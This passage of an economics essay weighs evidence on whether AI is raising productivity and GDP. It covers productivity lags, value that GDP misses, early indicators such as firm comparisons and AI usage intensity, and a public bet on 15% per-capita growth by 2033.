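One objection is that a lag can be used to excuse any lack of evidence. If weak productivity figures are equally likely whether a technology will transform the economy later or never will, their likelihood ratio is 1 and they support neither view. Electricity and computers are also selected examples. Historians discuss them because the gains eventually arrived, and pay less attention to technologies that people expected to raise productivity but that never noticeably did.

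Someone who expects a lag can answer this by saying in advance how long it will last and what should happen in the meantime. Suppose she expects AI to add one percentage point to annual productivity growth from 2030. By the calculation above, there is an 80% chance of detecting such a rise within about ten years, so if growth hasn't improved by 2040, she should largely give up that forecast.

Evidence from firms could count against her view sooner. If companies that reorganised around AI in 2026 produce no more per worker in 2030 than similar companies that didn't, others copying them will not raise productivity either. It would also count against her view if firms' use of AI stopped growing while productivity was still flat, because a lag can explain flat productivity only while the change is still under way.

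This defence is much weaker for someone who expects explosive growth soon. Anyone who forecasts 30% growth within ten years is assuming that AI will spread far faster than electricity or computers did, so they cannot cite the decades-long delays of those technologies if the growth fails to appear.

### Output that GDP misses

Some of AI's benefits may never appear in GDP. According to Carollo and colleagues, about half of American adults used AI outside work in 2025, mostly to find information and to write. GDP includes what they pay for a subscription but not any benefit beyond the price. If someone drafts a simple will with a chatbot instead of paying a lawyer $500, she still gets a will, but GDP is $500 lower.

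Growth figures can also understate the output of services that AI makes cheaper. Soto and colleagues note that statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue. Suppose a law firm halves its price for a standard contract and sells as many as before. Its revenue halves, and if the official price index misses the price cut, its recorded output halves as well.

Research causes a similar problem, because statisticians usually value the research a company does for itself at what it cost. A proof that AI finds for $1,000 therefore adds less to GDP than the same proof would if mathematicians had spent years on it.

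These omissions could easily hide a modest gain but probably not a transformation. American GDP is roughly $34 trillion, so if 135 million adults each got $500 a year more in value from AI than they paid for it, the missing benefit would be about 0.2% of GDP. To hide one percentage point of growth every year, the benefit would have to rise by about $2,500 per user each year. The omissions would also have to be larger than in the past, because GDP has always left out some of what people gain from new products.

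### Signs that could come sooner

Comparing firms can reveal an effect much sooner than national totals can. Suppose yearly growth in output per worker typically differs by 20 points between firms. By the two-standard-error rule, about 3,200 firms that use AI heavily and 3,200 that don't would be enough to detect a one-point difference in a single year. Detecting a change of that size in the national figures takes at least five years. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and well-run firms may adopt it first and would have grown faster anyway.

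The same difficulty arises when comparing industries. Soto and colleagues compare productivity in industries highly exposed to AI (information, finance and professional services) with that in less exposed ones. Productivity has grown faster in the exposed group, but the difference has been fairly steady over time, so AI probably did not cause it. A widening gap would be better evidence of an effect from AI, and it could appear before any change in the national figures, because a five-point gain in industries that produce a fifth of output adds only one point to the total.

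How intensively firms use AI is an even earlier sign. The Census Bureau asks firms about AI every two weeks, but the share of firms using it is a poor measure of how much of their work they do with it. The extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues, with growth of 15.4%, requires AI to be involved in 30% of all work by the start of 2030. To get there from 1.4% in mid-2026, that share would have to double about every ten months, reaching roughly 5% by the start of 2028. The scenario will be very unlikely if the share is still 2% then, and still possible if it has reached 5%, although the gain on each task could turn out to be small.

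Falling prices for services such as translation, bookkeeping and routine legal work would suggest that AI has made them cheaper to produce. Statisticians publish price data monthly, so this sign could come early. So far, the clearest price effects of AI have been increases. Prices for a group of consumer goods that includes computers and software rose by nearly 8% in the year to March 2026, after falling by about 3% a year over the previous three years. Data-centre demand for memory chips and storage contributed to the rise. Prices can also mislead, because weak demand can lower them without any gain in productivity, and firms may keep the savings from AI as profit.

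### A bet on 15% growth

Some of the people who disagree most about AI and growth have bet money on a forecast that can be checked against official figures. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) gives the terms as the economist Arnold Kling describes them. The bet is on whether real US GDP per person will rise by at least 15% in one year, measured from its previous peak, by the end of 2033. The philosopher Will MacAskill and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel are betting that it will, against Moll and the economist Robin Hanson. Moll owes the other side $80,000 if it does and receives $20,000 if it doesn't.

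The stakes imply a break-even probability of 20%. MacAskill and Patel should take the bet if they think the chance is higher, and Moll should take it if he thinks it is lower. But MacAskill and Patel may need to be somewhat more confident, because they would win money in a world where people are richer and an extra dollar matters less.

Because growth is measured from the previous peak, a recovery from a slump can't win the bet alone. If GDP per person fell by 10% and then rose by 15%, it would be only 3.5% above its old peak. The threshold is so far above normal growth that revisions of about a percentage point would matter only if the result were very close. That could happen in the extreme scenario, where total GDP grows by 15.4%, which would be very close to 15% per person after allowing for population growth.

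American output last grew this fast between 1941 and 1943, when the country was mobilising for war and still had workers and factories left idle by the Depression. The bet will therefore test only the most extreme forecasts. Moll would still collect his $20,000 if the economy grew by 8% a year, a rate that would double its size in nine years.
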